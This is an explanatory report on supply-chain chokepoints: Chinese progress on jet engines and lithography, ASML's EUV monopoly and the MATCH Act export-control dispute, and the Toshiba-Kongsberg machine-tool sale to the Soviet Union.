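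After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Western governments restricted arms sales, and China turned to Russia. The Soviet Union had refused for decades to sell China weapons, but after 1991 Russian engine makers needed the money. Moscow licensed the Su-27 fighter, shipped whole assembly lines and sent engineers to work in Chinese factories. Holderness and colleagues, using trade data from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, put Chinese purchases of the Su-27's engine, the AL-31F, at four in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011. They also say China reverse-engineered Su-27 technology and based its own engine, the WS-10, on it. Russian officials later complained publicly about the copying. The sales that gave Russia leverage over Chinese fighter production also helped China learn to replace it as a supplier.

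Espionage gave limited help. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) cites a 1985 CIA estimate that stolen Western technology saved Soviet weapons projects up to two years if they were well advanced and up to five if they were at an early stage. That is a useful saving but a small part of an engine programme that lasts twenty or thirty years. The Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun sought out experts at Western aerospace firms and tried to get them to share manufacturing data and speak to Chinese engineers. Holderness and colleagues conclude that China had not turned the stolen information into a competitive engine industry. They cite Chinese analysts who in 2017 blamed the country's lag on imitating instead of building up its own knowledge. Their evidence ends in about 2022, when they put the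 life of Chinese engines at no more than a quarter of that of Western ones.

### Where the Chinese engines stand in late 2026

Much of what has appeared since then comes from official claims, photographs and unnamed sources. The thrust figures for the two fighter engines come from VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ*, which gives no test data for them.

| Engine | Claimed or planned performance | What outsiders can see | Not public |
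|---|---|---|---|
| WS-10 (fighters) | 14 to 15 tonnes of thrust in recent versions | Most new Chinese fighter types carry it | Service life, failure rate |
| WS-15 (J-20) | 18 to 19 tonnes of thrust | Footage of production J-20s fitted with it | Measured thrust, service life, failure rate |
| CJ-1000A (C919) | Target of 13.5 tonnes of thrust and 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C | Test engines, one apparently on a military transport | Measured fuel use, service life, failure rate |

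The strongest evidence in the WS-10's favor is that the Chinese armed forces now trust it in aircraft where an engine failure would matter most. China first used it in twin-engine fighters, around 2010, and kept buying Russian engines for the single-engine J-10 for most of the following decade. The J-10 has since switched to the WS-10. The navy was slower, and in 2025 state television still showed a new J-15T carrier fighter with Russian AL-31Fs. Photographs from the Zhuhai air show in late 2026 show a J-15T in navy markings with WS-10s, according to UA.News' *China reportedly begins equipping carrier-based fighters with domestic engines*, which relays the South China Morning Post. Carrier engines have to survive catapult launches, hard landings and salt air. Photographs don't show how often mechanics have to replace a WS-10, so the old estimate that it lasts a quarter as long as Western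 engines may still be right or may be years out of date.

The WS-15, which China began developing in the 1990s, is the more ambitious engine. Trud's *Китай направи пробив*, a Bulgarian report based on Military Watch Magazine, says that individual J-20s flew with one WS-15 in January 2022 and with two in June 2023, and that the first production aircraft with the engine flew at the end of December 2025. It says the last big obstacle was the quality of single-crystal blades and powder-metal discs in mass production, which fits the account of the hot section above, since China could make good parts before it could make them routinely.

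If the claims are true, each WS-15 produces 180 to 185 kilonewtons of thrust, compared with 156 for the F119 in the American F-22 and 191 for the F135 in the F-35. But an engine can reach high thrust by running hotter, which wears it out sooner. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and Aakash dates the start of F135 production to 2009. Measured from those dates to the end of 2025, the frontier lag is sixteen to twenty years. Holderness and colleagues had put the historical lag of Chinese engines at about thirty years, so China seems to have narrowed the gap, if the WS-15 performs as described.

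The civil CJ-1000A is much further from use. Work on it began in 2007, according to Liu, or in 2009, according to Aakash, who says production was first planned by 2015. AirInsight says the engine first ran on a test stand in May 2018 and was later meant to be certified in 2025. By November 2026, a source at China's civil aviation regulator expected certification in about 2027 or 2028. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc sắp đưa động cơ phản lực nội địa lên C919*, which retells the source's interview from the South China Morning Post, adds that the engine has passed most of its tests, largely on the ground or in chambers that simulate high altitude.

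Even after the engine is certified, the state-owned planemaker, Comac, has to test it on the C919 before airlines can fly it on that aircraft, because new engines change the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and the flight controls. The regulator also has to inspect the production line of the engine's maker, the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC). Liu gives 2030 as the earliest date for commercial use, which may be optimistic given how often earlier dates slipped. AECC has some experience with civil engines. The regulator has certified its AES100, a small engine for helicopters and tiltrotors, but that is a much easier product.

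There is also reason to doubt the target of 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C. AirInsight's *CJ-1000A* (2025) describes the engine's fan size and bypass ratio as conservative compared with the LEAP's, and a lower bypass ratio wastes more energy in the exhaust. To burn less fuel than the LEAP despite this, the Chinese engine would need a better core, which means a better hot section. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, told the South China Morning Post that most Chinese airlines may still prefer the LEAP after the new engine is certified. He thinks China needs the engine for self-reliance and never intended it to replace every LEAP.

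Meanwhile Comac is short of engines. One source familiar with its plans expected about 15 deliveries in 2026, against a target of 28. Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* (2026) relays that forecast and describes finished airframes waiting in Shanghai without engines. Washington suspended engine exports in 2025 and has reportedly approved them case by case since then. These sources are unnamed, and people close to Comac have a motive to blame its suppliers, but the low number of deliveries is easy to check.

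### Russia had the skill, India had the licences

Russia started from a much stronger position than China. Its design bureaus had produced front-line military engines for decades, and in 2008 a firm in Perm began developing the PD-14, an airliner engine with about 14 tonnes of thrust. The Russian regulator certified it ten years later, in 2018. China's comparable engine has already taken nearly twice as long, which suggests that accumulated design skill greatly shortens development.

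Russia still didn't have an established airliner engine. The PD-14 was designed for the MC-21, which first flew in 2017 on American engines and didn't fly on Russian ones until 2020. Western suppliers withdrew after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the manufacturer had to replace many of the aircraft's other imported systems too. By the end of 2025 no airline had received an MC-21, so the PD-14 had no record in passenger service. Russia had also let its machine-tool industry decline. Holderness and colleagues report that the country imported 80% to 90% of its machine tools between 2009 and 2019.

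Russia learned less than it might have from an earlier joint venture, because a partner can work on an engine for years without learning to make its core, the hottest part. Safran built the core of the engine for the smaller Superjet airliner, and its Russian partner built the fan and the low-pressure turbine. When Safran stopped supporting the engine in 2022, Russia needed a whole new one. GE and Safran divide the LEAP's parts in a similar way, with GE responsible for the core.

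India tried to develop a fighter engine, the Kaveri, with much less money. The government approved the project in 1989 and expected to finish by 1996. India had no suitable high-altitude test facility, so it sent the engine to Russia for testing, where it failed in 2004. The engine was too heavy and gave too little thrust, and in 2008 India separated the project from the Tejas, the fighter it was meant for. India spent about 2,000 crore rupees in total, less than half a billion dollars, while a new American fighter engine costs several billion to develop. The Kaveri's failure is therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded Indian programme could have done.

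India's state-owned Hindustan Aeronautics has built a version of the Russian AL-31 engine under licence for about two decades, yet India still buys American engines for its Tejas fighter. GE delivered the first of 99 engines ordered in 2021 about two years late, which held up the aircraft. In 2023 GE agreed in outline to make a larger engine, the F414, in India and transfer much of the technology, but more than two years later the parties had not signed the contract. China and India both bought Russian engines, but only China then spent money for decades on its own successor. Licensed production seems to teach a firm to follow a process, but the firm has to develop and test its own engines to learn how to change that process.

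One reason so few countries make advanced jet engines is that richer countries often buy them instead of trying to develop their own. American and European suppliers are willing to sell to their allies, which would need to build many more aircraft to justify the cost of a separate engine. Sweden and South Korea use the American F414 in their own fighters. Japan, which ran a prototype engine with about 15 tonnes of thrust in 2018, decided to develop its next fighter with Britain and Italy.

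### Leverage over fighters has gone, over airliners it remains

Foreign suppliers have largely lost their leverage over China's production of new fighters. Most of that leverage was Russia's, since Western governments had few engine sales to China left to withhold after 1989. Russia can still make older aircraft harder to maintain by refusing to supply spare parts, but it can no longer stop China from building new ones. American engines probably still last longer and may well be better in other ways. That advantage would matter in a war, but the United States can't bargain with it as long as China can equip its air force without American engines.

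Suppliers have kept their control over civil engines. Every C919 in airline service flies on the LEAP-1C. A Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, is at least three or four years away, and will take longer to enter service abroad. *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that European flight tests of the aircraft were almost finished, but that nobody could say when it would be certified. Even then, the approval would not automatically cover a version with Chinese engines. An executive at the owner of Malaysia Airlines said that Western approval would improve the aircraft's chances (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). Russia's PD-14 has about the right thrust for the C919, but switching to it would require much of the same redesign and testing as the CJ-1000A, and Russia makes very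 few.

China depends on Western suppliers more for engine parts than for new C919 engines. Chinese airlines fly thousands of Boeing and Airbus aircraft, all with Western engines that need parts for decades. Withholding those parts would do far more damage than delaying a dozen or so C919s a year. But the engine makers would lose the repair income that pays for their engines, so they have good reason to lobby against a cutoff. A cutoff also wouldn't ground the fleet at once. Russian airlines lost official support in 2022 and kept many of their Western aircraft flying, partly by stripping others for parts and importing spares through third countries.

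## Why does one company make every production EUV machine?

Only ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whereas four firms make most of the world's large jet engines. Each EUV machine costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel need them to make their most advanced processors.

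Lithography is the printing step in chipmaking. A machine called a scanner projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and later steps carve the pattern into the material beneath. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build a chip layer by layer. In a dense pattern, the narrowest line a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

Line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

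The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines, the generation before EUV, shine 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet light through a film of water and have an aperture of 1.35. If k is 0.3, they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Most EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, but their wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, so with the same k they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. A factory can print finer patterns on an immersion machine by splitting a layer into several exposures, but this takes longer and makes errors more likely.

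### From a drop of tin to a wafer

The light comes from molten tin. ASML's *light and lasers* describes a generator that shoots out droplets about 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide at 70 metres a second. It produces 50,000 droplets a second, spaced about 1.4 millimetres apart. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, which gives a second, much stronger pulse a larger target. The second pulse turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. Each atom loses up to 13, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The plasma emits light at many wavelengths, including 13.5 nanometres.

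The German firm TRUMPF makes the laser, which amplifies its pulses in five stages. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* puts its average power at roughly 20 kilowatts, and World of Photonics at 30. Much of the physics is public. *Laser-to-droplet alignment sensitivity relevant for laser-produced plasma sources of extreme ultraviolet light* (Reijers, Kurilovich and colleagues, 2018) models how a droplet tilts, spreads and flies off when a laser pulse hits it off-centre, and checks the model by experiment. An engineer can learn from this how much an off-centre hit matters, but not how to build a source that hits more than four billion droplets a day.

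A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and directs it into the scanner through a small opening at the intermediate focus. The source power that ASML states is the power at this point. The collector sits close to exploding tin, so the source also has to keep debris from coating the mirror.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. An ordinary polished surface would reflect almost none of this light. The German optics firm Zeiss therefore coats its mirrors with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, so that the faint reflections from the layers add up. Zeiss takes months to make some of these mirrors.

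The mask, which carries the pattern for one layer, is also a mirror. More mirrors project its image onto the wafer at a quarter of the size. They can expose only a narrow strip at a time, so the mask and the wafer move in step while the strip sweeps across the pattern. Motors and sensors in the wafer stage have to place each new pattern within about a nanometre of the right position over the layers below.

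### Why the light has to be so bright

Even the best coatings reflect only about 68% to 70% of EUV light, according to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026). After eleven reflections at 70%, about 2% of the light remains (0.7^11), so a 250-watt source delivers about 5 watts to the wafer, before other losses. At 68%, only 1.4% remains, so a mirror maker whose coatings are two percentage points worse delivers over a quarter less light to the wafer.

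Each wafer needs a fixed amount of light, so a weaker source makes every exposure slower. The table assumes that a wafer needs 15 seconds of light from a 250-watt source and another 10 seconds for loading and measuring. It also assumes that the machine's $250 million price is spread over five years and that the machine runs 80% of the time. These are round figures chosen for illustration.

| Source power | Seconds per wafer | Wafers per hour | Machine cost per exposure |
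|---|---|---|---|
| 15 watts | 260 | 14 | $515 |
| 250 watts | 25 | 144 | $50 |
| 500 watts | 17.5 | 206 | $35 |

If a wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the machine time costs about $1,000 with the 250-watt source and more than $10,000 with the 15-watt one. A phone maker couldn't pay the higher price, but a government that wanted a few thousand wafers for its armed forces might. Doubling the power from 250 to 500 watts raises output by only 43%, because loading and measuring each wafer still takes 10 seconds, so ASML also had to make the rest of the scanner faster.

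### How ASML ended up alone

Much of the early research was public. Japanese researchers projected the first EUV images in the 1980s, and American national laboratories worked on the mirrors and light sources. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay the laboratories to develop the technology further. ASML joined in 1999, after promising to do research and buy components in the United States. The Japanese scanner makers Nikon and Canon, then its main rivals, did not get in.

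ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two more decades and billions of euros before its machines produced commercial chips in 2019. The light source caused much of the delay. According to the Tom's Hardware article *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the sources in ASML's demonstration machines produced about 10 watts in 2007, and those from the American firm Cymer still produced at most 11 watts in 2012. Cymer demonstrated about 40 watts in 2013. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019.

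Few investors would wait that long for a product that might never work, so ASML's customers helped to pay. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of the company for about €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research. ASML bought Cymer in 2013, which let it fund work on the light source directly and coordinate that work with the rest of the machine. In 2016 it agreed to pay €1 billion for just under a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business. A better light source is of little use if the mirrors overheat or the stage can't keep up, and ASML's investments gave its suppliers a reason to design their parts to work together.

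Cymer had a Japanese competitor, Gigaphoton, whose EUV light source reached 43 watts in early 2014 and 118 watts in a ten-minute test late that year. But Nikon and Canon had given up on production EUV scanners, so Gigaphoton had no scanner maker other than ASML to supply. A new rival to ASML would have needed a source, mirrors and a wafer stage at the same time, along with customers willing to let it learn on their production lines.

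The small number of customers probably explains why only one company makes EUV machines. Airlines buy thousands of large engines a year, enough for several manufacturers to recover their development costs. Only a handful of chipmakers buy EUV machines, and together they buy a few dozen a year. They might have liked a second supplier, but they would have had to pay for most of the development twice.

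### Machines that still need their maker

After ASML delivers a scanner, its engineers install it, replace worn parts, update the software and help the factory run it faster and more accurately. A government that can stop this work therefore keeps some leverage after the sale. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) cites an estimate that yields in Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months if servicing stopped.

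That estimate may be too short or too long, since nobody has tested it on a large fleet. Chinese chipmakers could strip some machines to repair others, as Russian airlines did with their aircraft, and hire ASML's local staff. But even a scanner that still runs is useless for advanced chips if its accuracy drifts by a few nanometres.

### How the export controls grew

The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. A Chinese customer had ordered one, and the machine contained too little American technology for the United States to block the sale under its own rules. In 2019 the Dutch let the export licence lapse. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

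In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The Dutch began requiring licences for ASML's best immersion machines in 2023. Later that year Washington extended its controls to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing for those two models. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, cites this as proof that allies will align their rules without an ultimatum.

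Export controls on EUV machines came before China had any, but the controls on DUV machines left Chinese chipmakers years to build up a stock. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts their purchases of DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese factories, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Chinese factories have used these machines to make some advanced chips without EUV, through repeated exposure, at a higher cost.

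### What China has built so far

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is China's oldest lithography programme and has come furthest. It makes dry machines, which have no water film and print coarser patterns. In Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, the firm claims that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines and are available over 92% of the time. It says their image quality matches that of foreign machines, but describes their throughput and alignment accuracy only as "closing in". These are the maker's own claims, published in a state newspaper, though its admission that a gap remains makes them more believable.

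Immersion machines are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. The company has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to the electronics company Huawei. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had been delivered by the end of July, while Potkin said only that they were due that year.

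These machines also still use foreign parts. UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, which relays the Financial Times, says that Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly still has a Zeiss lens, possibly bought second-hand. Chinese firms are developing replacements for the lens and the light source. World Journal's *華為余承東證實 中國正研發EUV曝光機* reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, has said China's chip production now relies on fully domestic DUV machines. That appears to conflict with UDN's account, in which SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, is testing domestic machines but still depends mainly on ASML's for volume production.

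Yu also confirmed that China is developing EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters had described a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, citing two people with knowledge of the project. A team that included former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. It fills almost a whole factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The team built it that large because they couldn't get enough power from a smaller one.

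The project shows how far a follower can get with hired specialists and old parts. China offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan to chip specialists working abroad, and some recruits in Shenzhen worked under false names. Reuters' sources thought the machine would have been nearly impossible to copy without the ASML veterans. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera over each desk records every step. This turns tacit knowledge into a record others can follow, but it can't show how Zeiss polished a mirror. The people close to the project said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics.

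The government's target is working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

### Fifteen watts, measured where?

In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, displayed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair but didn't switch it on. The company claims that the source produces more than 15 watts of EUV light, has run continuously for over 100 hours and uses 90% domestic components, though it hasn't said whether that is 90% by number or by value. Commercial sources now produce roughly 500 watts or more, and Schilling's *Lichtquelle zur Chipfertigung* reports that ASML plans to reach 1,000 watts.

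Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured its 15 watts at the plasma rather than at the intermediate focus. Langdao's own figures support this. It says that slightly more than 2% of its laser's 1,000 watts becomes EUV light, which makes a little over 20 watts at the plasma. A collector that caught all of this light and reflected 70% of it would pass on about 14 watts. Real collectors catch much less, so 15 watts at the intermediate focus seems very unlikely. If the 15 watts was measured at the plasma, the gap is wider than 500 to 15.

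The Chinese light source could still be useful for testing light-sensitive coatings, inspecting masks and developing mirrors. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away. Tom's Hardware expects development machines at most by then, since Cymer and ASML took about six years to raise their light source's output from 11 watts to 125–150 watts.

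### What a prototype still has to learn

A prototype EUV machine succeeds if it prints a pattern, but chipmakers judge a production machine by four measures that a demonstration barely tests. Throughput is the number of wafers it exposes per hour. Uptime is the share of the year in which it is available for use, and a light source that runs for 100 hours has covered only about four days of that year. Overlay is the error in placing one layer over another. If a wire on one layer misses its contact on the layer below, the chip fails however sharp both patterns are. Yield is the share of chips that work, which depends on the factory's other equipment as well as the EUV machine.

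As with jet engines, many faults appear only after long use, in this case over thousands of wafers. JP Morgan analysts made this point about Aishengna's machines when ASML's share price fell 8% in a day on news of them. Overlay is especially important for China because a factory that splits one layer over several exposures has to align them all. UDN reports that SMIC has tested Yuliangsheng's machine, a model for chips of the 28-nanometre generation, and is using repeated exposures to make 7-nanometre chips. (These labels name generations of chips and no longer match any dimension on them.) Yuliangsheng's machine may still need years of testing and adjustment before it works as efficiently as ASML's equivalent.

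Sceptics expect this stage to last a long time. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) dates the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7-nanometre chips to 2038. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, though he has an interest in investors believing it.

Others think China could move faster than ASML did. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the project is technically feasible and only its timing is uncertain, because China can copy a machine that already works. ASML, by contrast, spent years on designs that might have failed. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, argues that Huawei is coordinating thousands of suppliers and customers, and that export controls push Chinese factories to test domestic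 machines they would otherwise ignore. He thinks progress could surprise outsiders if those factories run enough trials.

ASML's history gives a rough way to compare these views. IBM and AMD made a working test chip with one EUV layer on an early ASML machine in 2008, eleven years before commercial production began in 2019. China's target for 2028 or 2030 is closer to that test chip than to commercial production. If China makes a comparable chip in 2030 and then needs half as long as ASML, it will reach production around 2035 or 2036, with a frontier lag of about sixteen years. Production could start earlier if the government accepts slow, expensive machines for a small number of chips, or much later if the mirrors prove harder to make than the light source. On present evidence, 2038 looks too pessimistic for the immersion machines, which are already in factory trials, but nothing public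 suggests that a Chinese EUV machine will be in production before 2030.

### The fight over the MATCH Act

American lawmakers want to close the gap that the DUV rules left open. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Allies would have 150 days to do so under the Senate text and 240 days under the House text. Under the Senate text, Washington could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If an ally still refused, the Commerce Department would have to restrict machines from that ally's companies itself.

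Although ASML is Dutch and the only maker of EUV machines, the United States can reach it this way because its machines contain American parts and software, as Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act* explains. ASML increased this exposure when it bought Cymer, which develops its light sources in San Diego.

The Act would cover all immersion machines. It would also require licences for repairs, spare parts and software updates at certain Chinese factories. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that officials would normally refuse these licences. China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. IO+ reports that lost service revenue is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales could be at risk.

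ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", and the European Commission also asked Washington to drop the Act. According to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should coordinate their controls rather than have them imposed. In early December 2026 Congress had not yet decided whether to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the Act with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

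Dassen has a commercial reason to make his argument, but the timing partly supports it. China's recruitment drive for chip experts began in 2019, the year the Dutch blocked the EUV sale, and Aishengna dates from the year they restricted the best immersion machines. SMEE is much older than either restriction, though, so the controls seem to have sped up an existing effort. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the Act, answers that whatever the West sells, Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out. If he is right, continued sales would bring ASML money for research but only postpone the competition.

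The ban on new machines would probably take effect slowly. UDN reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML DUV machines for three years of expansion, and Aishengna hopes to have increased production by then. A ban on servicing could hurt within 12 to 18 months, by one estimate, and would affect machines already making chips. It might also give China's own toolmakers their best chance to learn. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that Aishengna would probably take over the abandoned machines, study their data and hire ASML's local staff.

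## How well did control over precision machine tools hold?

Machine tools cut and grind rough pieces of metal into parts such as jet-engine discs and the frames of lithography machines. Unlike EUV machines, precision machine tools come from dozens of capable firms, including Mazak and Okuma in Japan, Hermle in Germany and Starrag in Switzerland. No single government can cut off a buyer, so the governments of the supplier countries have to act together.

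### Where the precision comes from

In a milling machine, a spindle spins the cutter while motors move the cutter and the workpiece relative to each other. The motors turn ball screws, which are threaded rods that push a nut along on rolling steel balls. Straight rails called linear guides keep the moving parts on course, and glass or steel scales measure their position. A computer called the numerical controller compares the readings with the programmed path many times a second and adjusts the motors to correct any error.

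An ordinary workshop makes parts accurate to about 50 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), roughly the width of a hair. Many aircraft parts and moulds need 10 to 20 microns, and the best machines are accurate to a few. At that level, even slight bending in the machine's frame matters. If the cutter pushes with 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person, and the frame bends by a micron for every 50 newtons, the cut is 10 microns off. Builders therefore use heavy, stiff castings. Heat matters even more, because steel grows by about 12 microns per metre for each degree Celsius. A one-metre ball screw that warms by 5 °C becomes about 60 microns longer. Builders cool the hottest parts and program the controller to allow for the remaining growth, a correction called thermal compensation.

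A basic machine moves along three straight axes. A five-axis machine can also tilt and turn the tool or the workpiece, so it can follow the twisted surface of a turbine blade or a propeller without an operator unclamping and resetting the part. The rotating axes also introduce errors. If one is off by five arcseconds, or 1/720 of a degree, a cut half a metre from that axis lands 12 microns out of place.

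When these errors are independent, their typical total is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table uses hypothetical machines with ten sources of error each.

| Machine | Size of the ten errors | Typical total |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 micron each | 3.2 microns |
| Follower | 2 microns each | 6.3 microns |
| Follower that makes one component perfect | nine of 2 microns, one of 0 | 6.0 microns |
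| Leader with one poor component | nine of 1 micron, one of 5 | 5.8 microns |

Every part of a precision machine tool has to be good, and so do the suppliers behind it. One bad bearing can erase most of a leader's advantage, and a follower gains very little by buying the best foreign controller if it builds the rest of the machine itself.

Much of the method is old and public. Joseph Whitworth, an English engineer, explained in 1840 how to make truly flat metal surfaces by rubbing three plates against each other in turn and scraping off the high spots. Some Japanese, German and Swiss builders still have fitters scrape the most important surfaces by hand, a few microns at a time, which takes years of practice to do well on a large casting. Builders also must know how long to let a casting settle before machining it, and how a particular design warps over a working day. A patent on a compensation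 method doesn't include those measurements. Compensation also removes only errors that repeat, so a controller can correct a slide that is always 10 microns off at the same point, but not one whose error changes each morning.

### What Toshiba and Kongsberg sold

During the Cold War, fifteen Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM. Its rules barred exporters from selling the Soviet bloc any machine-tool controller that could steer more than two axes at once, though a national government could make an exception for three. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes COCOM as a weak organisation that rested on no treaty, had about a dozen permanent staff and couldn't punish a member that ignored it. Each government checked its own exporters, and Norway had six officials for the job.

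In 1979, Soviet trade officials sought machines to mill ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell four for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape propellers up to 11 metres across. The buyers insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. The controllers could steer nine axes, which the Tokyo District Court (1988) explained as two five-axis units sharing one axis. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg also gave the Norwegian authorities false papers. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984, and engineers from both firms travelled there to set them up. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine also sold four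 five-axis machines for $10.7 million, disguised as drilling machines.

Customs officers did not detect the sale. In the best-known account, the Moscow representative of the small Japanese trading firm that had arranged it lost his job and tried to make Toshiba pay for his silence. When Toshiba refused, he wrote to COCOM in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from other clues. A Detroit newspaper made the sale public in April 1987.

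The court penalties were small. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, so the Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine only for supplying parts and software later. Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports a fine of 2 million yen, about $15,700, and suspended prison sentences for two executives. The fine was less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines. Other penalties cost far more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London values at over $100 million in lost trade. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio for the cameras. National Archives' *Executive Orders* records that the US government later stopped buying from the Toshiba and Kongsberg groups for three years, and banned imports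 from the two subsidiaries involved. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company.

A buyer needs only one willing seller, so a single defector can undo the restraint of all the others. Governments trying to coordinate their chokepoints in AI would face the same risk. Here the defector was Kongsberg. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988) shows that the firm's computer division had rarely made a profit and was close to collapse when it signed the deal. The division was strongest in complicated multi-axis controllers, which the rules stopped it from selling in the East. Many European engineers also thought that COCOM existed to protect American industry.

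By then, restricted equipment had been reaching the Soviet Union for years. Norwegian police examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold there since 1974 and found that 112 of the sales broke the rules. Most of these were three-axis models that Kongsberg would probably have been allowed to sell if it had asked, but 17 seriously exceeded the limits. In the mid-1970s Kongsberg had also supplied controllers for French five-axis machines, some of which went to the same Leningrad shipyard. The French government didn't accept that COCOM's rules covered those sales, so the allies disagreed about what they had promised to withhold.

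### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

A submarine's propeller is quieter if its blades are smooth and correctly shaped. The Soviet navy had learned from an American spy, John Walker, how easily the United States could track its submarines by their sound. A Pentagon official estimated that the new machine tools advanced Soviet propellers by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. According to King's College London, the alleged damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody could measure it well.

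The timing doesn't fit the larger claims very well. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the Victor III class of the late 1970s, and American officials contradicted each other on whether the propellers improved before or after the sale. Wicken points out that noise also comes from a submarine's machinery and the water moving past its hull, and that machinery was probably the main source in nuclear submarines. American and Norwegian experts apparently agreed that Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, as American yards still largely did.

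Hand-finishing is slow, though, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. The most convincing version of the charge, which Norwegian officials made at the time, is that the machines let the shipyard produce good propellers much faster. If so, COCOM had been limiting how fast the Soviet Union could produce propellers it already knew how to make.

### Russia replaces its suppliers

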